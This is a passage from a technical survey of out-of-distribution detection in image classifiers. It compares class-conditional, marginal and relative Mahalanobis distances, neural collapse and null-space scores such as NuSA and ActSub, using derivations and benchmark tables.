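|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | House numbers | LSUN | 43.4 | 76.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN | 98.4 | 98.6 |
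| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | LSUN | 98.4 | 93.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | House numbers | 97.9 | 78.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Adversarial images | House numbers | 67.5 | 88.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Adversarial images | House numbers | 93.2 | 78.4 |

In the first row, the class-conditional detector did worse than guessing, so it tended to rank the LSUN scenes as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 test images. The marginal detector beat it by 33 points. But the gap almost vanishes in the second row, which has the same network, class means, covariances and test images. The rows differ only in the tuning, which sets the weight of each layer and the size of the pixel shift. The failure in the first row must therefore come from weights that suited house numbers but not scenes.

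The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 showed the opposite pattern, with the class-conditional version ahead by 5 to 19 points. When tuned on adversarial images, each version did better on one of the two ResNets. Lee and colleagues had also tuned on adversarial images and reported 95.5% for the class-conditional detector on the pair in the fifth row, where Kamoi and Kobayashi got 67.5%. Two runs of nearly the same procedure differed so much that it's hard to read these gaps as evidence for or against using labels.

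The results are more consistent for DeepFool, an adversarial attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that will change its predicted class. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned detectors on some DeepFool images and tested them on others. The class-conditional distance scored higher than the version without class labels on all six combinations of network and training set. Most of the gaps were under 3 points, but on the CIFAR-100 ResNet the scores were 85.3% and 73.5%. On images made with FGSM, a cruder attack, both versions scored close to 100%, within 0.1 points of each other.

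### Adding a score based on the classifier's output

Kamoi and Kobayashi added the softmax-based ODIN score as an input to the logistic regression that combines the layers. With suitable tuning, this improved the class-conditional detector and usually the marginal one too. On the 18 combinations above, it never lowered the marginal detector's AUROC and raised it by up to 1.7 points.

The gains were larger on OOD sets that were not used to tune the detector. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, with the detector tuned on house numbers and tested on LSUN, ODIN alone scored 66.3%, the marginal distance 71.6% and the two together 84.5%. On TinyImageNet the scores were 68.2%, 74.1% and 86.3%. So the marginal distance, too, seems to detect something that ODIN misses.

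Adding ODIN also recovered most of what the marginal distance lost by ignoring labels. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet in the third row of the table, the class-conditional distance scored 98.4% and the marginal distance 93.0%. With ODIN, they scored 99.5% and 99.4%. On the DeepFool images for the CIFAR-100 ResNet, ODIN raised the marginal score from 73.5% to 87.7%, which is higher than the class-conditional score without ODIN. We would expect this if the missing information concerned the classes.

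The CIFAR-100 ResNet was an exception. With tuning on house numbers, adding ODIN lowered the marginal score on LSUN from 76.7% to 56.4%, and on TinyImageNet from 85.1% to 70.0%. ODIN alone had reached 93.9% on the house numbers but only 51.7% on LSUN, barely better than guessing. The regression presumably gave ODIN too much weight because it worked well on the tuning data. Two detectors with complementary information can still combine badly if their relative reliability varies with the kind of OOD input.

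### Why the two distances usually agree

A short derivation explains most of the agreement. The offset of a training input from the overall mean is the sum of its offset from its class mean and the offset of that class mean from the overall mean:

$$x-\mu_0 = (x-\mu_c) + (\mu_c-\mu_0).$$

To get the total covariance, multiply this sum by its own transpose and average over the training set. The cross terms vanish, because the offsets $x-\mu_c$ average to zero within each class. What remains is

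$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B, \qquad B = \sum_c \pi_c\,(\mu_c-\mu_0)(\mu_c-\mu_0)^\top,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of training inputs in class $c$. The first term is the within-class covariance, which Janiak and colleagues point out is the same matrix as the tied covariance of the Mahalanobis detector. $B$ is the between-class covariance. With $C$ classes, $B$ comes from $C$ offsets whose weighted sum is zero, so any one of them follows from the others. They span at most $C-1$ dimensions, and $B$ has rank at most $C-1$.

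The next step is to whiten the features, which means rescaling them so that the within-class variance is 1 in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated. The whitened vector is $z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu_0)$. Ordinary Euclidean distance between whitened vectors equals Mahalanobis distance under $\Sigma$ between the original ones. Now rotate the axes so that the first $r$ coordinates, with $r \le C-1$, contain all the differences between the whitened class means. We can also choose these axes so that the class means are uncorrelated along them. Write $m_{cj}$ for the position of class mean $c$ on coordinate $j$, and $\beta_j$ for the variance of the class means there. The total variance is then $1+\beta_j$ on the first $r$ coordinates and exactly 1 on all the others. The two distances become

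$$d_c(x) = \sum_{j\le r}(z_j-m_{cj})^2 + \sum_{j>r} z_j^2,$$

$$d_0(x) = \sum_{j\le r}\frac{z_j^2}{1+\beta_j} + \sum_{j>r} z_j^2.$$

The second sum is the same in both lines. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, which has ten classes and 512 features, the distances can differ in at most nine coordinates, and the other 503 contribute the same amount to each. With CIFAR-100, up to 99 coordinates can differ and at least 413 are shared.

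In the derivation, $\Sigma$ only has to be the average of the class covariances, so the classes don't have to be Gaussian or have equal covariances. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, found that the covariances of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer (ViT) differ by more than sampling error could explain, but the derivation still holds for such a network.

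The number of classes does matter. A ViT-B, a common size of vision transformer, has 768 features. The means of 1,000 classes can differ along all of them, so the argument no longer guarantees any shared part. Kim and Yoon face a related limit, since 1,000 equidistant class means need at least 999 dimensions. The two distances may still agree on such a network if the class means barely differ along most coordinates, but this has to be tested on each network.

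The distances differ on coordinates that separate the classes. For example, two equally large classes might have whitened means at −3 and 3 on a single such coordinate. The variance of the class means is then 9 and the within-class variance is 1, so the total variance on that coordinate is 10.

| Position of the input | Adds to class-conditional distance | Adds to marginal distance |
|---|---|---|
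| 3, at a class mean | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0, midway between the classes | 9 | 0 |
| 9, well outside both | 36 | 8.1 |

The marginal distance is smallest midway between the classes, three standard deviations from either mean. This may be why it does worse on DeepFool images. An image pushed just across a class boundary is likely to end up between two clusters, where only the class-conditional distance is large. With 100 classes, this can happen in up to 99 coordinates, compared with nine for CIFAR-10. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because the gap on the CIFAR-100 DenseNet was only 0.7 points.

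The example also shows that the two scores can disagree even when they share a large part. If the classes lie very far apart compared with their own spread, an input between them can get a huge class-conditional distance from nine coordinates alone. The tie at 93.92% therefore shows that the house numbers' distances from the class means in those nine coordinates, however large, did not improve their ranking overall.

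The shared coordinates are not the same as the low-variance principal directions. Each shared coordinate is a weighted combination of the features that has the same average in every class, and its original variance can be large or small. For example, if brightness varies more than any other feature within every class but has the same average in each, it is a high-variance direction that belongs entirely to the shared part. A low-variance direction can also separate two classes if each class varies little enough along it. The good performance of the marginal distance therefore doesn't prove that low-variance directions carry the signal. A detector could work equally well with and without labels even if all of its signal came from high-variance directions, as long as the class means did not differ along them.

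### Why subtracting the marginal distance can help

Ren and colleagues' findings seem to contradict this conclusion. They found that the marginal distance detects near-OOD inputs poorly, and that the class-conditional distance works better when one subtracts the marginal distance from it. This difference, $d_c(x)-d_0(x)$, is the relative Mahalanobis distance, and an input's score is its smallest value over all classes.

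Class labels clearly helped when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were tested against each other. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the marginal distance had an AUROC of 52.88%, little better than guessing, while the class-conditional distance reached 74.91%. With the datasets swapped, the marginal distance scored 83.81% and the class-conditional distance 88.49%. These scores involved no tuning on OOD data and no combination of layers, so they test the labels more cleanly than most of the comparisons above.

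Because the shared sum is the same in both distances, it cancels exactly when we subtract:

$$d_c(x)-d_0(x) = \sum_{j\le r}\left[(z_j-m_{cj})^2 - \frac{z_j^2}{1+\beta_j}\right].$$

The relative distance therefore uses only the class-separating coordinates. If OOD inputs have larger shared sums than ID inputs, subtracting the shared sum loses signal that could help detect them. Subtracting helps when the shared sums are similar, because it removes noise, and there can be a lot of noise across hundreds of coordinates.

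A simulation by Ren and colleagues, in which only one of 1,024 dimensions separates ID from OOD inputs, shows how much the other dimensions can hurt detection. Along the useful dimension, the two ID classes had means of −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the OOD inputs had means of −3 and 3. An OOD input is therefore about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds roughly 64 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of 45. The difference in this noise between an OOD input and an ID input has a standard deviation of about 64, as large as the contribution from the useful dimension. The OOD input should then have the larger distance about 83% of the time, which matches the AUROC in the simulation. The relative distance removed the 1,023 useless terms and raised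 the AUROC to 100%.

Results on real data mostly show the same pattern. The DNA sequences in the table come from ten known classes of bacteria, and the OOD set contains 60 other classes. The ViT had already been trained on a large image collection, and Ren and colleagues tested it before and after fine-tuning (further training on the ID classes).

| ID set and OOD set | Network | Class-conditional AUROC (%) | Relative AUROC (%) |
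|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.91 | 81.01 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 88.49 | 89.71 |
| Bacterial DNA | Trained from scratch | 53.10 | 68.98 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, no fine-tuning | 67.19 | 79.91 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 94.42 | 93.09 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ViT, no fine-tuning | 84.88 | 89.73 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ViT, fine-tuned | 99.87 | 98.82 |

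With ten classes of bacteria, at most nine coordinates remain in the relative distance after the subtraction, and it detected out-of-distribution inputs far better than the full class-conditional distance did. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, the DNA network's test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the full distance's AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10%. The relative distance improved along with the accuracy and then levelled off.

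Both findings can be true. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in the shared coordinates. The marginal distance did just as well without its first nine principal directions, which hold nearly all of the differences between the classes, so the shared part must do well by itself. The marginal and class-conditional distances both contain this part, so the labels add nothing here. But CIFAR-10 images seem to have much the same shared sum as CIFAR-100 images, which leaves little in the marginal distance to separate them. The class-conditional distance has a useful part and a noisy part, and the relative distance keeps only the useful part.

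If this is right, the relative distance should do worse than the full distance whenever the shared part contains signal. Ren and colleagues did not test the relative distance on house numbers, but their results with a fine-tuned ViT fit this prediction. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the relative distance put 1.18% of pairs in the wrong order, nine times as many as the full distance. The shared coordinates must have helped there, even though this is a near-OOD test. Subtracting the shared part therefore does not always help with near-OOD inputs, and Janiak and colleagues also found that it helped some pretrained networks and harmed others.

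Ren and colleagues describe the relative distance as a likelihood ratio, which compares how well an input fits one class with how well it fits the training data as a whole. Linderman and colleagues relate it to a model in which the known classes are a sample from a larger population of classes, so a new input always has some probability of belonging to an unseen class. Under certain conditions, the relative distance closely tracks the log-odds of a known class against a new one.

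This makes sense for CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, where the OOD images show new kinds of objects in the same style of photograph. House numbers are less like a new class from the same population. Checking whether an input belongs to the population at all helps detect them, but the relative distance discards the coordinates needed for that check. The proof by Linderman and colleagues also requires the total variance to be much larger than the within-class variance in every direction. The two variances are equal on the shared coordinates, so the proof doesn't cover networks with more features than classes, such as those trained on CIFAR-10. In their experiments, however, the two scores stayed close.

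Labels can also help without any subtraction. Kim and Yoon measured an input's distances to all the class means, not only the nearest, and added the variance of those distances to the score. An ID input is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, so its distances vary more than an OOD input's. Their detector improved on every other Mahalanobis-based detector they tested, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as the ID sets. Where the distances include a shared sum, it is the same for every class and can't affect the variance, so the added term depends only on the class-separating coordinates.

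### Scoring the two parts separately

A detector can adjust how much the shared part counts instead of simply keeping or cancelling it. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) scores the class-separating and remaining coordinates separately, then adds the scores with an adjustable weight. It first whitens the features with the within-class covariance and applies linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions with the most variance between classes relative to the variance within them. The top directions span the class-separating space, and everything perpendicular to them forms the remaining space.

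An input's score in the class-separating space is its distance to the nearest class mean. Its score in the remaining space, where the classes overlap, is its distance to the mean of all the training data. If Chen and colleagues had kept every class-separating direction, squared both distances and added them with equal weight, the result would have been the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance. Instead, they left the distances unsquared and gave the remaining space a weight of 5 for a ResNet-50 and 1 for a ViT.

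Both networks classify the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and Chen and colleagues assigned 1,000 directions to the class-separating space, one more than the class means can span. The other 1,048 are therefore shared in the strict sense, and measurements confirmed that the variance between classes along them was close to zero. The ViT has 768 features, and they assigned 500 directions to the class-separating space, so the remaining 268 are only the directions that separate the classes least. The table gives averages over six OOD sets.

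| Score | ResNet-50 AUROC (%) | ResNet-50 FPR95 (%) | ViT AUROC (%) | ViT FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis distance | 86.64 | 53.20 | 94.27 | 27.22 |
| Remaining space alone | 86.56 | 53.74 | 93.72 | 30.35 |
| Both spaces, weighted | 87.23 | 49.85 | 94.44 | 26.38 |

On the ResNet-50, a score that ignored every difference between the class means had an AUROC less than 0.1 points below that of the full distance. This extends the CIFAR-10 finding to a network with 1,000 classes, although Chen and colleagues still needed labels to work out which coordinates to ignore. On the ViT, the same score's AUROC was about half a point below that of the full distance. Adding the class-separating space back with its own weight lowered the FPR95 by about 4 points on both networks. Compared with the full distance, this weighted score lowered the FPR95 by more than 3 points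 on the ResNet-50 but by less than 1 point on the ViT.

The averages hide differences between the OOD sets. The class-separating space did better on three of them: two collections of scenes (SUN and Places) and one of plants and animals (iNaturalist). The remaining space did better on the other three, which include a set of close-up textures. Different OOD inputs stand out in different parts of the feature vector, which agrees with the account of the relative distance. In an ablation on the ResNet-50, the weighted sum beat both separate scores over a wide range of weights, so the benefit does not depend on a precise choice of weight.

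The two-part score also lowered the FPR95 on image encoders with no classification layer. On a network trained to place images of the same class close together, the FPR95 fell from 46.95% with the class-conditional distance to 40.10%. On CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, it fell only slightly, from 78.00% to 77.57%.

Much of the performance depended on whitening. When Chen and colleagues used plain Euclidean distances in both spaces instead, the FPR95 on the ResNet-50 rose from 49.86% to 74.56%. When they skipped only the initial whitening and rescaled the features within each space afterwards, the FPR95 was 53.65%. So dividing by the within-class variance matters in the remaining space too, even though it contains directions of every size.

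Chen and colleagues also compared their remaining space with the residual outside the principal subspace. The length of the residual gave an AUROC of 84.01% on the ResNet-50 and 92.44% on the ViT, compared with 86.56% and 93.72% for the remaining space. Only the remaining space had whitened features, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage comes from choosing directions by class separation instead of by variance.

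## Why would unfamiliar inputs stand out where training data barely vary?

The low-variance directions may carry so much of the detection signal simply because there are so many of them. To check this, we need to know how much a single direction can contribute. Suppose that OOD features have variance $\sigma_i^2$ along principal direction $i$, and that their mean lies a distance $\delta_i$ from the ID mean along it. Their average squared offset from the ID mean is then $\sigma_i^2+\delta_i^2$. The Mahalanobis distance divides this by the ID variance $\lambda_i$, so the expected contribution is

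$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\!\left[\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}\right]=\frac{\sigma_i^2+\delta_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

The average is 1 for in-distribution (ID) inputs. Janiak and colleagues measure how well a direction separates ID from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs by subtracting the ID average from the OOD average.

Suppose $k$ feature directions are independent and Gaussian, with the same means for ID and OOD inputs, but the OOD variance is 1.2 times the ID variance in each direction. The squared Mahalanobis distance over these directions then has a mean of $k$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2k}$ for ID inputs, and a mean of $1.2k$ for OOD inputs.

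| Directions in the sum | ID average | OOD average | Rise, in ID standard deviations | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.14 | 53 |
| 9 | 9 | 10.8 | 0.42 | 60 |
| 500 | 500 | 600 | 3.16 | 98 |

All directions are equally informative here, and one alone is almost useless for detecting OOD inputs. Yet 500 together detect them nearly perfectly, because the rise in squared Mahalanobis distance grows with the number of directions, $k$, while the standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. The same effect could explain why 503 low-variance directions beat nine high-variance ones in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test.

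We can also use the example to work out what variance ratios would produce the reported AUROCs. The nine high-variance directions would reach 88% if the OOD variance were about 2.3 times the ID variance, and the 503 low-variance directions would need a ratio of only 1.15 to reach 94%. Taken literally, these ratios mean that each high-variance direction carried more signal than each low-variance one.

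But real directions are not independent. If their contributions to an input's distance rise and fall together, extra directions mostly repeat the same evidence, and 503 of them may provide only as much as far fewer independent ones. This seems to happen in practice. Müller and Hein showed that in many models small feature vectors get small Mahalanobis distances, which can hide OOD inputs whose features are smaller than those of ID inputs.

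The number of low-variance directions also can't explain how Rippel and colleagues detected defects so well with only about 16 of them, or why *MaRS* found a larger average ratio per direction where the variance was low. Extra directions help only if the ratio is above 1. In the CIFAR-100 test by Ren and colleagues, the ratio was close to 1 along most directions, and adding them made detection worse.

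OOD inputs would stand out more in low-variance directions if the ratio of OOD variance to ID variance grew as the ID variance fell. Suppose OOD inputs have the same variance as ID inputs plus an extra 0.01 in every direction. Where the ID variance is 9, the ratio is 1.001, a negligible difference. Where the ID variance is 0.01, the ratio is 2. We still need to explain why a network would remove variation from the features of familiar inputs but leave some in those of unfamiliar ones.

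### Training and neural collapse

Unfamiliar inputs may stand out in low-variance directions because of how the classifier is trained. Training encourages the network to suppress variation that doesn't help to separate the classes, since tighter classes are easier to tell apart. The training loss depends only on the training inputs, so nothing forces the network to suppress the same variation in unfamiliar ones.

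Neural collapse is the extreme case. Kim and Yoon list four properties of a fully collapsed network:

- The features of each class shrink to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means lie at equal distances from the overall mean and at equal angles to one another. With $C$ classes, the cosine of that angle is $-1/(C-1)$.
- The weight vector of each class points from the overall mean towards that class's mean.
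- The classifier always picks the class with the nearest mean.

If each class collapsed to a single point in feature space, a network with ten classes and 512 features would map all ID inputs to ten points, which span nine dimensions. The other 503 directions would have no ID variance, so even a tiny offset along one of them would distinguish an OOD input. Real networks collapse much less than this, but partial collapse would have a milder version of the same effect.

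The pattern Kim and Yoon found in the Mahalanobis distances partly fits this account. In-distribution inputs lie close to one class mean, while out-of-distribution inputs are comparatively far from all of them, so training had not pulled these inputs toward a class mean in the same way.

But these total distances don't show which directions the extra distance comes from. If training shrank the ID classes by the same factor in every direction, the ratio would rise equally in all of them. Collapse would then explain why unfamiliar inputs stand out, but not why they should stand out most where the variance is smallest.

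Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tested whether stronger collapse goes with better detection. Across the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the correlation between the two was 0.77. To try to strengthen collapse, they then added a small block of layers, called a projector, after the encoder (the main part of the network) and fixed its weights in the symmetrical arrangement that collapsed class means have. The collapse measure below is the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a lower value means stronger collapse.

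| VGG17 features | Collapse measure | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.766 | 94.92 |
| Encoder of the modified network | 2.175 | 87.62 |
| Trainable two-layer projector | 0.498 | 74.00 |
| Fixed one-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37 |
| Fixed two-layer projector | 0.393 | 65.10 |

Collapse may help detection, but it isn't the only thing that matters. The best detector had strongly collapsed features, but the one-layer projector's features were slightly more collapsed and it did 22 points worse. The encoder's features were far less collapsed than the ordinary network's, yet it detected more OOD inputs.

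A bigger problem with using this as evidence about low-variance directions is that Harun and colleagues scored inputs with the energy score, which depends only on the logits. If an OOD input differs along a direction that has no effect on the final layer's output, that difference doesn't change the score. Their result is about how collapse changes the classifier's outputs, and collapse might affect a Mahalanobis detector differently.

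### When training removes the signal too

A small linear model shows a gap in the training account. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) consider inputs of the form $x = ya + s$, where $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$), $a$ is a fixed pattern that distinguishes the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes features $z = Ax$ and classifies them, with a penalty on large weights. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions perpendicular to $a$ adds to the penalty without improving classification, so the best solution omits it. If an out-of-distribution input then differs from an in-distribution input by some $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$, their features differ by $A\delta = 0$, and the detector cannot tell them apart.

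In this model the suppression is built into the weights, so it applies to every input. For unfamiliar inputs to stand out, the suppression has to depend on regularities that hold only in the training data. For example, a network might compute two features that respond equally to every training image. The difference between them would have almost no variance on in-distribution data, but it would be unusually large for an unfamiliar image that triggered only one of them. Deep networks can learn such features, but the training loss doesn't guarantee that they will.

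*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, makes the argument in terms of information theory. If all the training images are X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another. The paper proves that a network that keeps only the information it needs for its labels would discard this fact. Real training doesn't compress that far, but the paper still reports a false-positive rate of 53% when a network trained on medical images had to detect handwritten digits as out-of-distribution, even though they look nothing like medical scans.

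The 2026 paper then measured what happens outside the class subspace, which is spanned by the few directions that hold most of the variance and separate the classes. It used eight narrow datasets, including microscope images of colon tissue, satellite pictures, food and rocks. Collapse was severe in most of them. In the colon images, for example, variation within classes made up only 0.9% of the total variance.

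Even so, OOD inputs had a longer component outside the class subspace than ID inputs in 38 of 40 splits of the data. So training had suppressed variation outside that subspace in both groups, as the linear model predicts. It had usually suppressed it more in the ID inputs, which must be true for the training account to hold.

Whether a detector can use small differences along low-variance directions depends on how it weights each direction. Suppose the ID variance along a direction is 0.000001 and the OOD variance is four times that. Euclidean distance misses the difference because both variances are tiny. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides by the ID variance, so the direction contributes an average of 1 for ID inputs and 4 for OOD inputs. But detectors often add a small constant to every variance so that the covariance matrix can be inverted reliably. With a constant of 0.001, the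 contributions shrink to about 0.001 and 0.004, which are too small to matter next to those from other directions. Yang and colleagues argue that the Mahalanobis distance fails for this reason.

In the paper's own tests, the method failed less than most alternatives. The table shows results for OOD images from other domains and for images of held-out classes from the same domain, averaged over the eight datasets. The false-positive rate here is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs, which reverses the roles of ID and OOD inputs in the usual FPR95.

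| Features and score | Other domains (%) | Same domain, new classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on each dataset, energy score | 52.69 | 73.92 |
| ResNet-50 trained on each dataset, Euclidean nearest neighbours | 34.98 | 70.28 |
| ResNet-50 trained on each dataset, Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 70.12 |
| DINOv2 trained further on each dataset, Mahalanobis | 22.30 | 68.30 |
| DINOv2 left unchanged, Mahalanobis | 1.09 | 81.21 |

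The last two rows are the most informative because both start from the same pretrained network. Without any training on the ID classes, DINOv2 detected images from other domains almost perfectly. Training on those classes removed part of this signal, raising the false-positive rate from about 1% to 22%. Training helped only with new classes from the same domain.

Detection can still work well when collapse is severe. With the further-trained DINOv2, the false-positive rate for other domains was 0.06% on the colon images and 0.16% on kidney tissue, two of the datasets with severe collapse. It was 59.78% on the rocks, which showed the least collapse. The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues measured collapse on the ResNet-50, not on this network, and the rock dataset is very small. But if collapse were the main cause of failure, we would expect roughly the opposite order.

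One remedy is to train the ResNet-50 to also predict the part of DINOv2's features that doesn't separate the classes. This cut the Mahalanobis false-positive rate from 25.55% to 13.94% for other domains and from 70.12% to 59.07% for new classes. The extra task trains the network to keep variation that it could discard if it only had to predict class labels.

### Directions that the classifier ignores

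Another explanation starts from the final layer's weights instead of the training data. The logits are $Wx + b$, where each row of $W$ is the weight vector of one class. The null space of $W$ contains every direction $q$ for which $Wq = 0$, so adding any multiple of $q$ to a feature vector leaves the logits unchanged. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the null space of a ResNet-50 has at least 1,048 dimensions. A ViT-B has fewer features than classes, so its null space may contain only the zero vector.

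Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, built a detector on this blind spot. Their method, NuSA, computes

$$\mathrm{NuSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert Px\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert},\qquad P=W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}W.$$

The matrix $P$ keeps the part of $x$ that can affect the logits and removes the part in the null space. If the first part has length 4 and the second has length 3, the whole vector has length 5 and the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means that $x$ has no part in the null space. The detector flags inputs with low scores because a large share of their feature vector cannot affect the logits.

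Cook and colleagues also added the NuSA score to the training loss, which is hard to reconcile with the detection rule. Minimising the loss lowers the scores of the training inputs and pushes them into the null space, but at test time a low score marks an outlier. They describe both steps as intended and don't resolve the conflict.

A small experiment tested NuSA on features from a network trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier with one hidden layer took these features as input and learned some of the ten classes, while the rest served as outliers. The results for five known classes were averaged over all 252 ways of choosing them. NuSA hardly changed classification accuracy. It detected outliers better than several standard methods, but worse than nearest-neighbour distance and two others, and the scores of known and unknown classes overlapped a good deal. The network that supplied the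 features had also been trained on all ten classes, so the "unknown" ones were not really new to it.

The score works better on an ordinary network with no special training. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a large ImageNet classifier and reported an AUROC of 95.50% on close-up textures, higher than that of scores based on logits or softmax probabilities. So at least for textures, the part of the features that the classifier ignores contains a strong signal.

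### Splitting the features by their effect on the output

The null space includes only directions with no effect on the logits. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) extended the idea to directions with very little effect. It used singular value decomposition, which writes the weight matrix as $W = USV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in feature space, and each has a singular value on the diagonal of $S$. A step of length 1 along one of these directions changes the logits by a vector whose length is that direction's singular value. A step along a direction with singular value 10 therefore changes the logits 100 times as much as an equal step along a direction with singular value 0.1.

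They called the directions with large singular values decisive and the rest insignificant, and chose the split so that the two parts of the training features had about the same average length. They scored an input by the cosine similarity between one part of its feature vector and the same part of the feature vectors of the most similar training inputs. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

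| Part of the feature vector | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Near-OOD FPR95 (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 70.18 | 73.74 | 76.34 | 60.50 |
| Whole vector | 71.75 | 70.11 | 87.77 | 40.80 |
| Insignificant | 67.51 | 76.27 | 92.74 | 29.30 |

For detecting far-OOD inputs, the part that matters least to the output was the most useful of the three, and adding the decisive part back made detection worse. For near-OOD inputs, the part that matters least to the output was the least useful. This makes sense if near-OOD images differ from ID images mainly in the kind of object they show, since the decisive directions separate kinds of objects.

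The complete method, ActSub, multiplies this similarity score by an energy score computed from the decisive part, after rescaling the features with an existing method called SCALE. ActSub reached an AUROC of 84.24% on near-OOD inputs and 96.96% on far-OOD inputs, compared with 81.36% and 96.53% for SCALE alone. The decisive part alone reached 84.90% and 93.58%, so adding the insignificant part raised AUROC only for far-OOD inputs. But it lowered the FPR95 for both, from 56.39% to 52.60% for near-OOD inputs and from 29.31% to 14.29% for far-OOD inputs.

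Zöngür and colleagues suggest that the insignificant directions help detect unfamiliar inputs because training hardly changes the features along them. Changes along a direction that doesn't affect the logits don't affect the loss either, so the features there might stay close to those of a random network, which can still distinguish many kinds of images. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the final weights change throughout training, and a direction in their null space at the end may have mattered earlier. Training also changes the earlier layers, which produce the features along both the significant and insignificant directions.

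The result also doesn't carry over to every network. On MobileNetV2, a smaller classifier, the insignificant part averaged only 76.20% AUROC over four OOD sets, below the 78.43% of plain softmax confidence. Its AUROC was 96.42% on textures but 70.43% on plants and animals.

### Low weight is not low variance

The training data can vary widely along a direction that the classifier ignores. Suppose one feature has an ID variance of 9 and a weight of zero for every class, while another has a variance of 0.01 and large weights. NuSA uses the first feature to detect OOD inputs. A Mahalanobis detector is far more sensitive to an offset along the second feature than to the same offset along the first.

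Under complete neural collapse, the weight vectors would span the same space as the differences between class means, so the directions with no ID variance would be the same as those with no effect on the logits. The ResNet-50 studied by Zöngür and colleagues was far from complete collapse. The direction that raises every logit by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, lined up almost perfectly with the singular vector for the smallest nonzero singular value of the weights. But in the training features, it was most closely aligned with the direction of largest variance.

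They compared four ways of choosing the insignificant part, with the same similarity score for each.

| How they defined the insignificant part | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low variance: outside the 512 directions that hold 95% of the variance | 64.10 | 71.55 |
| Low variance, plus the direction that raises all logits equally | 65.68 | 90.62 |
| Null space of the weights | 66.43 | 92.20 |
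| Small singular values of the weights | 67.51 | 92.74 |

Adding one direction to the low-variance part raised the far-OOD AUROC by 19 points. That direction overlaps strongly with the direction of largest variance, so much of the signal on this network lay where the training data vary most.

Low-variance directions can still be useful, though. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, which may be the most important part of the signal in these directions. If an OOD input's offsets along them have ordinary proportions but are all twice as large as they should be, their contribution to the squared Mahalanobis distance is four times as large, while the cosine similarity is unchanged. Wang and colleagues used the length on a different network and found that the residual outside the principal subspace outperformed NuSA on both textures and images of plants and animals. Which definition works better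 seems to depend on both the network and the score.

### What has to be true for detection to work

All of these explanations assume that unfamiliar inputs leave the region that familiar inputs occupy. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) states precise conditions for this. Let $h(x)$ be any list of features computed from an input, and let $M=\mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x)^\top]$ be the average over ID inputs. If the ID features never leave some subspace, $M$ has no component outside it. The paper's first theorem shows that if $h$ is continuous at $x$ and $h(x)$ has any component outside that subspace, then $x$ lies outside the ID distribution. For example, if the second feature is exactly zero for all ID inputs, a value of 0.01 proves that an input is OOD.

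In practice we only have an estimate of $M$, and small errors blur the edge of the subspace. Suppose the true matrix has rank $C$, with smallest nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda_C$, and the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$. An input is then certain to be OOD if the share of its squared length inside the estimated subspace is below

$$1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_C-\varepsilon}.$$

With $\lambda_C = 1$, it is enough for just over 2% of the input's squared length to lie outside when $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but more than 22% must lie outside when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches a third of $\lambda_C$, the bound falls to zero and no longer provides a guarantee.

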